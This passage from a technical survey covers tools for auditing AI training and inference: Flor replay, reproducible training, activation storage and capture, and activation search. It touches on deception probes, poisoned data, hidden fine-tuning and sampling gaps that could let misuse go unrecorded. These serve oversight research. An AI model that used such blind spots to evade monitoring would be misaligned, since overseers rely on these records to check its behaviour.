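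A checkpoint may lack something the program needs, such as the schedule that sets the learning rate, and Flor cannot always detect this. In automatic mode, Flor therefore reruns the quick parts of the program from the beginning and loads saved results in place of the slow parts.

### The cost of recording and replaying

Flor decides how often to save by comparing the time it takes to save with the time it takes to train. After each pass through the inner loop, it saves a checkpoint only if

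M / C < n / (k + 1) × min(1 / (1 + c), ε)

M is the time needed to save a checkpoint, and C is the time needed to run the inner loop once. The loop has run n times so far, and Flor has saved k checkpoints. The user sets ε, the largest acceptable overhead, which was 6.67% in the tests. The number c is the ratio of loading time to saving time, and the term containing it ensures that replay is worthwhile. With the measured c of 1.38, that term is 0.42, so the smaller ε sets the limit. If an epoch takes 5 minutes and saving takes 1 minute, Flor saves about every third epoch, or 1 minute of saving for every 15 of training.

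Garcia and colleagues tested Flor on eight training jobs, including image classification, speech recognition and translation. Saving checkpoints in the background cut their average overhead from 4.76% to 1.74%, and no job exceeded the 6.67% limit. Without the rule above, two fine-tuning jobs would have had overheads of 91% and 28%, because their checkpoints were large and their epochs were short.

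When the new logging statement was outside the inner loop, Flor's replay was 7 to 1,123 times faster than rerunning the whole job, and the longest jobs gained the most. When the statement was inside the loop, replay was faster only because it used more machines. For a job of 200 epochs on 16 GPUs, replay could be at most 15.4 times faster, because some GPUs had to rerun 13 epochs. Flor came fairly close to that limit.

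After a replay, Flor compares the new logs with the original ones and warns the user if the loss or accuracy differs. This is a sensible check for a developer, but an auditor could also continue the replay from epoch 57 to epoch 60 and compare a hash of the resulting weights with a hash of the saved checkpoint. If the hashes match, the values logged during the replay are almost certainly those of the original run.

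### FlorDB: querying many past runs

Engineers often want to ask the same question about dozens of old runs, each with slightly different code. *Multiversion Hindsight Logging for Continuous Training* (Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2023) extended Flor into FlorDB, which presents all runs as one table. Each run adds rows, and each logging statement adds a column. If an old run did not log a value, the cell for that value is empty until a replay fills it.

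Their example is an engineer who regularly updates a vision model for self-driving cars. The model's overall score stays around 0.70, but a colleague notices that it is missing pedestrians. The engineer adds a line to the latest code that computes a separate score for pedestrians, then enters this command:

`python -m flor replay f1_ped "tstamp >= '2023-06-23'"`

FlorDB finds every run since 23 June, inserts the new line at the matching place in each old version of the code and replays the necessary parts. In the example, the pedestrian score falls from 0.52 in June to 0.24 in late August. The engineer can then go back to a version from before the drop.

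FlorDB chooses among four kinds of replay:

| Replay | What FlorDB runs | A question it could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix scan | The code before training starts | How did the program prepare the data? |
| Suffix scan | The code after training, using the final checkpoint | Does the finished model pass a new test? |
| Validation scan | The tests in each epoch, using saved checkpoints | When did the model start to fail? |
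| Range scan | The training itself, over a chosen stretch | How large were the gradients in epoch 57? |

FlorDB estimates how long each replay will take, with an error of at most 5%, and asks the user to confirm before starting. In tests on six models, using a machine with a single GPU, replay time grew in proportion to the number of versions. The largest model was GPT-2, an early language model of 548 MB. When storage is short, FlorDB can keep as few as two checkpoints per run, one from the middle and one from the end, which is still enough to replay the whole run in half the original time.

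Garcia, Chasins and colleagues (2024), in *Flow with FlorDB*, apply the method to whole pipelines, including data preparation and corrections from human reviewers. The uses they plan to demonstrate include applying a new policy to past runs, for instance to find one that used a poisoned dataset. This suits investigations because auditors often learn what to ask only after something has gone wrong.

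### Replay at frontier scale

The four kinds of replay would require very different amounts of computation for a frontier model. A validation scan could run a new safety test on every saved checkpoint without retraining, and it would need only the weights. If a model turned out to help with cyberattacks, the scan would show roughly when in training it acquired the ability.

A range scan of a large training run would be expensive. Suppose training took 90 days on 20,000 GPUs and the laboratory kept 200 evenly spaced full training states. Replaying the stretch between two of them would take about 11 hours on all 20,000 GPUs, which is 216,000 GPU-hours, or around $430,000 at $2 per hour. A laboratory might pay this to investigate one serious incident, but an auditor could not check much of the run this way. Flor's method of replaying many stretches in parallel would not help much, because each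 stretch would need its own large cluster to finish quickly.

The replay may also differ from the original run, because GPUs often add numbers in whatever order they become available, which changes the rounding. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) says that two runs of one configuration end up as meaningfully different models even when they differ only in effects this small. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) shows that different types of GPU can produce different weights even with the same random seed and data order. An approximate replay could be good enough to estimate the average gradient size in epoch 57, but it might not reproduce a brief spike in the loss.

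Developers also want training to be deterministic, because a run that repeats exactly is much easier to debug. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is increasingly standard in industry. However, it can be slower. FlashAttention-3 is a program that computes attention, one of the main operations in a language model, and its deterministic mode can reduce throughput by up to 37.9%. *DASH* recovers some of this loss by scheduling the work better, which makes attention's backward pass up to 1.28 times faster.

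*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese open-weight model, describes deterministic software for pre-training, post-training and inference, with minimal loss of speed. This is probably the best evidence that exact repetition is practical for very large models. It does not show that an outsider with other chips could repeat DeepSeek's training, or that DeepSeek has kept the training states and data needed to do so.

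### Training that other people can check

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish *deterministic* training, which repeats exactly on the same machine, from *reproducible* training, which repeats exactly on different kinds of hardware. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can replay any step of its pre-training on an ordinary processor, an Nvidia GPU or an Apple computer, and get the same bits.

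To achieve this, the team had to remove several differences between chips. Its software always adds numbers in the same order. It rounds after a multiplication and again after the addition that follows, where some chips would round only once. It treats extremely small numbers as zero, because Apple's GPUs do. It computes each random number from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the result does not depend on how a chip divides up the work. It also keeps the training data in the same order however many machines are used.

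Gensyn published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. The audit program replays a step on one device by doing the work of each GPU in the cluster in turn and combining the results in the order the cluster used. At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, one high-end H100 GPU would need roughly 15 minutes per step, or about a day for the 100 steps between two checkpoints. They propose that many volunteers each check a few steps, so that together the volunteers cover the whole run.

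However, the reproducible software trained 5.2 times slower than standard software on six machines with eight GPUs each, even though it used lower-precision numbers to save time. At the same precision as the standard software, it was 8.8 times slower. Computing a hash at every step reduced the speed of the lower-precision version by a further 22%. The team could train on only about a tenth as much data as a comparable open model used, and its model did worse on benchmarks.

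A frontier laboratory is unlikely to accept a fivefold slowdown. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* instead proposes that the developer give the auditor extra information that cancels out the differences between their hardware. The client asks for a check only if it suspects something. More simply, auditors could supervise replays on the laboratory's own machines. This would require only deterministic training, but the auditors would have to make sure that the machines were running the agreed code.

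### Reinforcement learning needs more records

OPEN-1B covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a fixed dataset. Much of a frontier model's behaviour comes from later reinforcement learning, in which a grader, which may be another model, scores the model's answers. The task may take place in an environment such as a simulated computer or a live website. A replay that starts from the right weights will still differ from the original run if the grader has changed or the website no longer exists.

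Random choices during training also affect the resulting model. *WinDOM* (2026) describes three reinforcement-learning runs that used the same starting checkpoint and recipe but different random seeds. The models' scores differed by up to 0.9 percentage points. By contrast, testing one finished model three times on different GPUs gave identical scores.

There is also a problem inside the training system itself. Laboratories usually generate answers with one program and train on them with another, and *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) shows that the two can compute noticeably different probabilities from the same weights. Many training methods weight each token by the ratio

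r = p<sub>training</sub> / p<sub>generation</sub>

The ratio should be 1 when both programs use identical weights. If rounding leads one program to compute 0.30 and the other 0.25, the ratio is 1.2, which changes the model's update. Several groups have removed this mismatch. *Detent* (2026) lists four projects that make the two programs agree bit for bit, and *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes fully reproducible reinforcement learning with SGLang and a training framework called slime. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses the harder case where the two programs split the model across GPUs differently.

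A laboratory could avoid part of the problem by storing the generated answers, their token probabilities and their scores. Ten million answers of 10,000 tokens each would take about 400 GB at 4 bytes per token, and the probabilities would take another 400 GB. The total is small compared with the 12 TB needed for one full training state of a trillion-weight model. An auditor could then recompute the weight updates without running the environment again. To check whether the scores were fair, the auditor would also need the grader, its instructions and whatever the environment returned to the model.

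### How far the history can be trusted

ModelDB, MLflow and PROV records show what a developer says happened. An auditor can use them to find the right dataset or engineer and to spot contradictions. Flor lets people ask questions that nobody thought of during training, and a frontier laboratory could adopt the cheaper part of the idea now by keeping checkpoints and running new tests on them. None of these systems protects against a dishonest developer, who controls the database and can rewrite Flor's code history. To guard against this, an auditor needs a replay of training that produces the same weights, as in the protocol of Xia and colleagues.

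Even an exact replay covers only the steps that the auditor checks. To establish a model's full history, the auditor would have to verify an unbroken chain of steps from the first random weights to the deployed ones. If a company secretly fine-tuned the model after the last recorded checkpoint, every earlier record would still pass the auditor's checks. Comparing the last recorded hash with the hash of the deployed weights would reveal the extra training, but not what it consisted of.

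Replay also requires the original data. If a laboratory deletes part of its training set because of a copyright settlement or a privacy request, nobody can exactly replay the training steps that used the deleted data. An auditor who expects such deletions would need to check those steps before the data is deleted.

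## MISTIQUE and DMI-Lib: storing a model's activations

Checkpoints and training logs don't contain activations. If a laboratory says that a probe on layer 40 detects when its model is lying, anyone checking this claim needs that layer's activations, and can either read a stored copy or run the model again. *MISTIQUE* (Vartak, da Trindade and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that can do both and picks the faster option for each request. Three of its four authors had also worked on ModelDB.

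### Activations as a table

MISTIQUE is meant for engineers who want to know why a model made a mistake, such as labelling a frog as a ship. They might ask for the ten images that most strongly activate neuron 35 in layer 13 (a neuron is one position in a layer's output), or compare a whole layer's average activations across all classes of image.

The system treats each layer's output as a table, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron. It cuts the table into blocks of rows (1,000 in the tests) and handles each column of a block as a separate piece, so a request for a few neurons can leave most of the table on disk. To save space, MISTIQUE can also reduce the detail it keeps:

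| Method | What MISTIQUE keeps | Size compared with 32-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision | Each number, rounded to 16 bits | 1/2 |
| 8-bit quantisation | Which of 256 bins each number falls into | 1/4 |
| Threshold | Whether each number exceeds a chosen level | 1/32 |
| Pooling | The average of each 2 × 2 patch in an image layer | 1/4 |

Storing only the threshold result saves space but makes it impossible to apply a different threshold later. MISTIQUE's other way to save space, which loses no information, is to hash each piece of a column and store identical pieces only once.

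### Reading or rerunning

To choose between the two ways of getting the activations of layer i, MISTIQUE estimates how long each would take:

T<sub>rerun</sub> = T<sub>load</sub> + n · s<sub>x</sub> / ρ + (n / b) · Σ<sub>j ≤ i</sub> t<sub>j</sub>(b)

T<sub>read</sub> = n · s<sub>i</sub> / ρ<sub>d</sub>

Here n is the number of inputs, T<sub>load</sub> is the time to load the model, s<sub>x</sub> is the size of one input, and ρ is the speed of the disk. The model processes inputs in batches of b, and t<sub>j</sub>(b) is the time layer j takes for one batch. The sum stops at layer i because later layers aren't needed. In the second formula, s<sub>i</sub> is the stored size of layer i's activations for one input, and ρ<sub>d</sub> is the reading speed after allowing for decompression. MISTIQUE reads the stored copy if one exists and T<sub>read</sub> is no greater than T<sub>rerun</sub>.

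A related formula determines whether to store a layer in the first place:

γ = q · (T<sub>rerun</sub> − T<sub>read</sub>) / S

where q is the number of queries for that layer so far and S is the storage it would take. The result is the number of seconds saved per gigabyte, and MISTIQUE stores the layer once γ passes a threshold that the user sets. For example, if a layer takes 60 seconds to recompute, 5 seconds to read and 10 GB to store, each query adds 5.5 to γ. With a threshold of 50, MISTIQUE would store it at the tenth query.

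This rule works well for an engineer who keeps returning to the same layers, but an investigator may want a layer that nobody has queried, and would then have to rerun the model to get it.

### What the tests found

The largest test used VGG16, a version of the VGG classifier, which the team fine-tuned to sort 50,000 small images into ten classes. Storing every layer's activations for ten checkpoints took 350 GB after ordinary compression, about 2,000 times as much as the images. Pooling cut this to 58 GB. Removing duplicates as well cut it to 6 GB, but only because fine-tuning had left the first 13 layers unchanged, so all ten checkpoints computed the same activations there. For a smaller network trained from scratch, pooling cut storage from 242 GB to 39 GB, and removing duplicates made little difference.

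Reading stored activations was 60 to 210 times faster than rerunning the model for the last layer, and 2 to 42 times faster for layer 11. For the first layer, rerunning was up to 2.5 times faster than reading, because that layer takes a single step to compute but produces 65,536 numbers per image. The last layer requires running the whole network but produces only ten numbers per image, the model's final scores, so the 210-fold gain is for data that takes up almost no space. The network processed all the images in 19 seconds without storing anything, 56 seconds when it also stored pooled activations, and 252 seconds when it stored everything in full.

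Vartak and colleagues also measured how much the lossy methods changed the results of two common analyses. One scores how similar a layer's activations are to the model's final outputs, from 0 to 1. The other finds the 50 images whose activations are closest to those of a given image.

| Analysis | Full precision | 8-bit | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of layer 6 to the output | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.610 |
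| Similarity of layer 16 to the output | 0.789 | 0.787 | 0.746 |
| Correct neighbours found, layer 11 | 100% | 94% | 74% |
| Correct neighbours found, layer 19 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The team still made pooling the default because the 8-bit version took 1.5 times as much space and six times as long to read. An engineer looking for similar images can probably manage with 37 of the 50, but an auditor who reported a similarity of 0.61 when the true figure was 0.89 would be wrong. Pooling also makes little sense for a language model, because neighbouring numbers in its vectors, unlike neighbouring points in an image, aren't particularly related.

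### The arithmetic for a large language model

Suppose a language model has 100 layers, and each outputs a vector of 16,384 two-byte numbers for every token. The activations take up

100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes ≈ 3.3 MB per token

so a billion tokens fill about 3.3 PB, or 3,300 TB. This counts only one vector per layer, and each layer computes many other numbers on the way to it. The tokens themselves can be stored as identifiers of 4 bytes each, which comes to 4 GB. A conventional model of this shape would have roughly 300 billion weights, or 600 GB. Together, the tokens and weights take up over 5,000 times less space than the activations, and the weights need storing only once however many tokens the model processes.

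By MISTIQUE's formulas, stored activations at this scale also save time for someone who needs one layer, such as layer 50, but not for someone who needs all of them. A model performs about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so 64 GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations per second can process the billion tokens in about 6.5 hours. This would cost around $830 at $2 per GPU-hour. Reading all the stored activations at 10 GB per second would take almost four days. Reading only layer 50 would take 55 minutes, while rerunning the first 50 layers would take over three hours.

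Keeping the inputs and the exact weights takes far less storage than keeping the activations, and it is enough as long as somebody can repeat the computation. The inputs must include everything the model received, such as hidden instructions and web search results, and should also include the tokens it generated. An auditor can then feed the whole text back through the model without having to reproduce the random choices made during the original conversation. The recomputed activations may still differ slightly from the originals if the rerun uses a different batch size or different software.

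### What interpretability projects store

Researchers who study the inside of language models often do keep the activations. Many train sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The researchers call these directions features and hope each one corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as fraud or a particular city.

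Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, report saving about 20 PiB of activations (roughly 22,500 TB) to train more than 400 sparse autoencoders on Google's Gemma 2 models. They used 32-bit numbers, so the activations for 8 billion tokens at one position in one layer of the 9-billion-weight model took up about 100 TiB. For the successor project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 PB for the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion weights. The technical paper by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), also called *Gemma Scope 2*, says the team trained autoencoders at three positions in every layer.

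Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than regenerating them once. This seems to contradict the arithmetic above because they compared storing activations with recomputing them repeatedly for new autoencoders. They trained many autoencoders on the same layer and wanted to be able to retrain them at will. They add that limited disk space or slow disks would favour recomputing.

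Smaller groups have made different choices. *Llama Scope* (2024) generated activations during training and discarded them, which made it possible to train autoencoders for an 8-billion-weight model on a single GPU. It estimated that saving them first would have required about 2 TB of storage and a disk that could read 500 MB per second. However, training a second autoencoder on the same layer meant computing the activations again. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) supports both storing and recomputing activations, and measures how many times a project must reuse them before storing becomes faster. For a training run on 300 million tokens from a 1-billion-weight Llama model, compression reduced the stored activations from about 20 TB to about 4 TB.

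Investigators might need only a small part of an audit archive, and only once, so it is better to keep the inputs and weights there than the activations.

### What compression can lose

CLT-Forge's compression introduces an average reconstruction error of 12.5%. Whether that is acceptable depends on where the error falls. In *How Small Can We Go?*, Yeung (2026) stored activations from two small language models, GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, in various compressed formats and then repeated several analyses on the compressed activations.

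The simplest 4-bit format sets one scale for each token's vector, based on the largest number in it. In language models, a few positions in the vector regularly hold far larger numbers than the rest. If the largest is 3,000, the levels are about 430 apart, and values of 5 and 50 both round to 0. On GPT-2, probes trained on activations in this format lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy. Rescaling each position separately before rounding takes the same space, and probes trained on activations in a format that did this were as accurate as probes trained on the original activations.

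Sparse autoencoders were much more sensitive. When Yeung retrained one on identical data with the same random seed, the result was identical. But when one in a million of the stored numbers changed by the smallest possible amount, only 70.5% of the original features reappeared. The figure was 60.6% after rounding everything to 16 bits and 23.0% with a new random seed. Under a looser definition of a match, 89.8% reappeared after the smallest changes, so most of the features lost in that case had shifted somewhat rather than vanished. Still, if a laboratory reports that a certain feature tracks deception, an auditor needs the laboratory's own autoencoder, because training a new one may not produce that feature even from an almost perfect copy of the activations.

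A single error figure can also be misleading. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that unusually large activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction. Their autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B accounted for 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance in the other directions. A compressed archive could likewise show a low overall error if it preserved a few huge numbers accurately but damaged the rest.

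MISTIQUE's 8-bit method has a different weakness. It divides values into 256 bins of about equal count, so the highest 0.4% all share one bin. Over a billion tokens, that bin would hold about 4 million values for a typical neuron, and their order would be lost. Someone investigating a rare and dangerous behaviour may well be looking for the most extreme of these values.

### DMI-Lib: copying activations from a running model

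MISTIQUE runs a saved model on a fixed dataset. DMI-Lib, described in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), instead collects activations while a language model is answering requests. This can slow the model down, because GPUs work fastest when they can repeat a fixed series of operations without waiting for the computer's main processor, the CPU. The usual way to capture activations in PyTorch, the most common software for building neural networks, is to call a function on the CPU each time a chosen part of the model finishes, and the GPU often has to wait for that function.

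DMI-Lib users mark each place of interest in the model's code with a *hook point*, which takes two lines of code. When the model reaches a hook point, a small program on the GPU copies the activation into a reserved area of GPU memory, and the model continues running. This area is one part of a buffer called Ring². The other part is a list of short entries giving the position and length of each copied activation, which the CPU can check with little overhead. The CPU also keeps a separate queue that records which request, tokens and hook point each activation belongs to.

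A separate thread on the CPU monitors the list. When enough activations are ready, it moves them to the computer's main memory in one batch, matches them with the notes, splits them by request and sends them to the ClickHouse database. It does this while the GPU works on the next tokens. If a model runs on several GPUs, each has its own buffer and labels its part of the data.

The buffer fills up if activations arrive faster than the link between the GPU and the CPU can carry them. Users can choose fewer hook points to avoid this. They can also choose whether the model waits for space or DMI-Lib skips some requests. DMI-Lib can skip the newest requests first or give priority to those that match a pattern, such as a certain opening phrase.

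### The cost of observing, and its limits

Yu and colleagues tested DMI-Lib on an Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. They used Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have 4 to 14 billion weights. The batch tests used requests from two public collections of chatbot conversations.

| Test | Slowdown with DMI-Lib | Slowdown with other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Batch, one hook point per layer and two for the output | 1.0–3.3% | 20–57% |
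| Batch, seven hook points per layer | 0.4–6.8% | 34–71% |
| Online serving, moderate load | About 6% on average | Several times slower with one tool, about twice as slow with another |
| 325 hook points, including attention patterns | 575–726% | 807% |

In the online tests, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second. The main tests kept the database in memory, which is faster than a disk. In a separate test, writing to a disk made a run 4.9% longer than the same run without a database. The last row of the table shows results for an overloaded link. In one such case, skipping some requests reduced the slowdown from 692% to 56% but left the record incomplete.

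Some signals, such as attention scores, can't be captured in normal operation. These scores measure how much each token draws on each earlier one, and many researchers study them. Fast attention programs such as FlashAttention compute them in small pieces and never write the full set to the GPU's main memory, so a hook point has nothing to copy. The team did capture attention patterns from a small model by switching to a slower program, but an auditor who did this would be examining a slightly different computation from the one run for users.

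Hook points can also change the model's output. Compilers often merge several operations and keep the numbers between them at high precision, but a hook point between those operations makes the GPU round the numbers to 16 bits and write them out. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, hook points for the queries and keys, the two sets of vectors from which the model computes attention scores, changed the output. The other hook points that DMI-Lib could reach, including those for the main vector passed from layer to layer, left it bit-for-bit identical. When the model used 32-bit numbers, none of the hook points changed the output. An auditor could therefore collect the most widely studied activations from a working service without altering its answers, but should check this again for each model and software version.

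DMI-Lib collects activations with little overhead, but it doesn't reduce the storage they need. If the 100-layer model from the earlier example processed 10,000 tokens per second, it would produce 33 GB of activations per second, or about 2.8 PB per day, so a company would have to keep only a sample. If a dangerous behaviour occurred in 20 conversations and the company kept a random 1% of all conversations, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. Skipping the newest requests under heavy load would bias the sample by leaving gaps at the busiest times, and somebody who knew this could misuse the model then.

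### What to keep for an audit

A second auditor who has the probe and its labels could recompute a result from stored activations without access to the model's weights, which a laboratory might refuse to share. But the stored activations don't prove which model produced them, or from what text. To check this, someone with access to the weights would have to rerun a random sample of the inputs and compare the new activations with the stored ones.

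Stored activations also cannot show what would have happened if the model's internal state had been different. Vartak and colleagues list several kinds of analysis that their system cannot perform from stored data alone, including those that alter an input or measure how sensitive the output is to it. To test whether a feature causes deception or merely accompanies it, researchers usually need a working model so they can change the feature and see whether the behaviour changes.

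For most inputs, a laboratory could keep the complete text, the exact weights, the software settings and a 32-byte hash of each token's activations. The hashes for a billion tokens would take up 32 GB. If the laboratory's inference was deterministic, an auditor could use them to confirm that a later rerun had produced exactly the same numbers. Keeping a single layer in full for the same tokens would take 33 TB. This might be enough for some probes, since Goyal, Cen and Ho found that the layer nearest the output was the crucial one for detecting lies, but it would not help an investigator who later needed another layer.

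A fuller record is worth keeping for the few conversations that support a serious finding. The activations from all 100 layers for a 10,000-token transcript take up 33 GB at their original precision, which fits on an ordinary memory stick. A laboratory that saved them when it first noticed the behaviour would still have the evidence if nobody could reproduce the run.

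## DeepBase and DeepEverest: searching activations for concepts and examples

Researchers who study a model's activations mostly run two kinds of search. DeepBase automates the first, which starts from a concept, such as verbs or profanity, and looks for the units (neurons or other internal components) that track it. DeepEverest speeds up the second, which starts from a few units and looks for the inputs that activate them most.

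### DeepBase: comparing units with a hypothesis

For *DeepBase*, Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) looked for the code behind 11 published studies of this kind and found it for only six. Each script ran to hundreds or thousands of lines and worked for one type of model, dataset and analysis. Yet the studies all made much the same comparison, between the activity of some units and a pattern that a person could describe.

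DeepBase users write that pattern as a *hypothesis function*, a small program that gives a number for every symbol in the input. Suppose a network completes database queries one character at a time, and a researcher suspects that it has learned to detect the keyword SELECT. For the text `SELECT 1 FROM a`, the function returns 1 for each of the first six characters and 0 for the other nine. DeepBase runs the network on the same text, records each unit's activation at each character and measures how well the two series match. The default measure is correlation:

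r = Σ(u<sub>t</sub> − ū)(h<sub>t</sub> − h̄) / √(Σ(u<sub>t</sub> − ū)² · Σ(h<sub>t</sub> − h̄)²)

where u<sub>t</sub> is the unit's activation at character t, h<sub>t</sub> is the value of the hypothesis function, and ū and h̄ are their averages. A unit that output 0.9 on every character of the keyword and 0.1 everywhere else would score 1. An unrelated unit would score close to 0.

A concept may also be spread across many units, so DeepBase can train a probe to predict the hypothesis from a whole layer. It then reports the probe's accuracy and the weight the probe gives each unit. A grammar parser or a set of labelled images can supply dozens of hypotheses at once, so researchers don't have to write every one by hand.

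The working system is a Python library, but Sellam and colleagues also designed an extension to SQL with a new INSPECT clause. Their example finds the units that detect SQL keywords at each stage of training:

| Clause | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| `SELECT M.epoch, S.uid` | Return the training epoch and the unit's identifier |
| `INSPECT U.uid AND H.h USING corr OVER D.seq AS S` | Correlate units with hypotheses over the input texts, and call the results S |
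| `FROM models M, units U, hypotheses H, inputs D` | Use these four tables |
| `WHERE M.mid = U.mid AND M.mid = 'sqlparser'` | Take the units of the model named "sqlparser" |
| `AND U.layer = 0 AND H.name = 'keywords'` | Use only layer 0 and the keyword hypothesis |
| `GROUP BY M.epoch` | Treat each epoch separately |
| `HAVING S.unit_score > 0.8` | Keep units that score above 0.8 |

An auditor could change the last two conditions on the data, for instance to search another layer for another concept, without writing a new program.

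### Where the speed comes from

The largest tests compared 194,560 pairs of units and hypotheses. DeepBase saves time in four ways. It runs the network on 512 records at a time and updates the scores after each block, so it computes activations only for the data it needs. It stops once the estimated error falls below a limit the user sets. It combines the probes for all the hypotheses into one network with many outputs, which a GPU can train in a single process. It can also keep the output of the hypothesis functions and reuse it for the next version of the model, which helps when the functions rely on a slow parser.

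The paper's summary reports a speed-up of up to 72 times over an ordinary Python program, but its detailed results give 72 times as the average and 96 as the maximum. The slowest test took 10.3 minutes. The networks tested were small, with 512 units in the standard setup.

Stopping early is risky when the concept is rare. Most scores settled within a few thousand records of 30 characters each, or very roughly 100,000 characters. If a pattern occurs once in a million characters, the system will probably stop before processing an example of it.

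Sellam and colleagues also tried DeepBase on an English-to-German translation model. In one layer, it selected 372 units for verbs, 62 for conjunctions such as "and" and only 9 for punctuation. They ran the same analysis on an untrained copy with random weights. Probes could find full stops in both models, but they could find most higher-level grammar only in the trained one. This control is useful for an audit because a high score means little if an untrained network gets it too.

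### DeepEverest: finding the inputs that excite a group of neurons

*DeepEverest* (He, Daum and colleagues, 2021) speeds up the second kind of search. A user chooses some neurons in one layer and asks for the inputs with the highest combined activation, or for those most similar to a given input. Storing every activation of ResNet50, an image classifier, for 10,000 images took 1.35 TB. Without stored activations, every query required running all the images through the network. A query about three neurons in a late layer took 121.6 seconds this way, and running the network took all but 0.2 seconds of that.

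An ordinary search index requires choosing the neurons in advance, and a layer with thousands of neurons has far too many possible groups to index each one. DeepEverest therefore indexes every neuron separately. It runs each image through the network once. For each neuron, it sorts the images by activation and divides them into partitions of equal size. It discards most of the activations, keeping each image's partition number and the highest and lowest values in each partition. With 64 partitions, a partition number takes 6 bits, compared with 32 for an activation. DeepEverest uses the partitions only to choose which images to rerun, so its answers are exact, unlike those from MISTIQUE's 8-bit bins.

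In this invented example, a user wants the two images, out of six, with the highest total activation across two neurons. Each partition holds two images, and when the query starts, the index contains only the partitions and their limits.

| Image | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (top) | 7 (top) | 16 |
| B | 8 (top) | 3 (middle) | 11 |
| C | 4 (middle) | 6 (top) | 10 |
| D | 7 (middle) | 5 (middle) | 12 |
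| E | 2 (bottom) | 1 (bottom) | 3 |
| F | 1 (bottom) | 2 (bottom) | 3 |

DeepEverest starts with the top partition for each neuron, which contains A and B for neuron 1 and A and C for neuron 2. It runs the model on those three images, and the two highest totals are 16 for A and 11 for B. Every other image is below the top partition for both neurons, so it can have at most 8 on neuron 1 and 6 on neuron 2, for a total of 14. One of them could still beat B's 11, so the search continues.

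The middle partitions contain only one new image, D. Its total of 12 puts it ahead of B. The remaining images, E and F, can have activations of at most 4 on neuron 1 and 3 on neuron 2, for a total of 7. Neither can overtake D, so DeepEverest stops and returns A and D without running the model on E or F. A search that looked only at each neuron's top images would have missed D. The stopping rule works for any way of combining activations in which a higher activation never lowers the score.

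### What "instance optimal" guarantees

With less than 20% of the full storage, DeepEverest was between 1.35 and 63.5 times faster on ResNet50 than running every image through the model. The gain depends heavily on how many neurons the query covers. In a late layer of VGG16, with 64 partitions and 10,000 images, a search for similar images had to run 159 images for one neuron, 618 for three and 2,227 for ten. He and colleagues explain that the distances between different pairs of images become nearly equal when there are many neurons, so the algorithm can rule out fewer images.

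DeepEverest's algorithm is provably *instance optimal*. For every dataset and model, the number of inputs it runs through the model is within a constant factor of what any other correct algorithm would need, apart from algorithms that make very lucky guesses. The proof compares it with the classic threshold algorithm, which works from complete sorted lists of activations. If that algorithm would read d entries from a list before stopping, DeepEverest reads at most d + 2R per neuron, where R is the size of a partition. With 10,000 images in 64 partitions, 2R is about 312. The guarantee is only relative to other algorithms, so a query can still be slow. If d is 6,000, DeepEverest may have to run the model on most of the dataset.

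A user who can accept approximate answers could analyse a sample. In *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis*, Mehta, Portillo and colleagues (2020) select extra images from near the boundaries between classes, where classifiers make most of their mistakes. On a set of handwritten digits, a 5% sample contained 85 of the model's 107 errors, while a random sample of the same size contained one. Their 5% samples identified the 100 most active neurons with 98% precision for the digits, but only 70% for a smaller set of galaxy photographs. Sampling is much better suited to finding the neurons that respond most to a kind of image than to finding the images that excite a neuron most, since a random 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing the strongest image.

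### Features and tokens in language models

Database research on this problem still uses small networks. For example, *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries* (Paul, Quadir and colleagues, 2026) uses SQL to find neurons that keep switching on and off during training, and one of the networks it studies has 224 hidden neurons. Moving to language models changes both the units and the inputs.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. Google's PAIR research group gives the common explanation that models may need to represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers therefore prefer to search the features that sparse autoencoders extract. DeepBase's method adapts easily to this, with features in place of neurons and tokens in place of characters.

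DeepEverest's index is a worse fit for autoencoder features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) gives a typical size of 16,384 to 262,144 features per autoencoder, with fewer than 1% active on any one input. If an average feature is inactive on over 99% of tokens, all of its activity falls into the top one of its 64 equal partitions, and the other 63 contain only zeros. Listing the tokens on which each feature is active would be simpler. With 16,384 features, 100 of them active per token, and 6 bytes per entry, the lists for a billion tokens would take 600 GB, while storing a six-bit partition number for every feature and token would take about 12 TB.

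Rerunning selected inputs is also harder, because a token's activations depend on the text before it. If one token in 64 belonged to the top partition and those tokens were scattered at random, about 87% of 128-token passages would contain at least one, so the system would have to run most of them. Real concepts cluster in certain texts, which would help, but longer passages would make the problem worse. For language models, running the text once and keeping the lists of active features probably makes more sense.

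*Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) says that interpretability methods are still largely incompatible with realistic multi-GPU use of models with more than 10 billion weights. Its system, like DMI-Lib, is meant to solve this problem.

### Searching public collections of features

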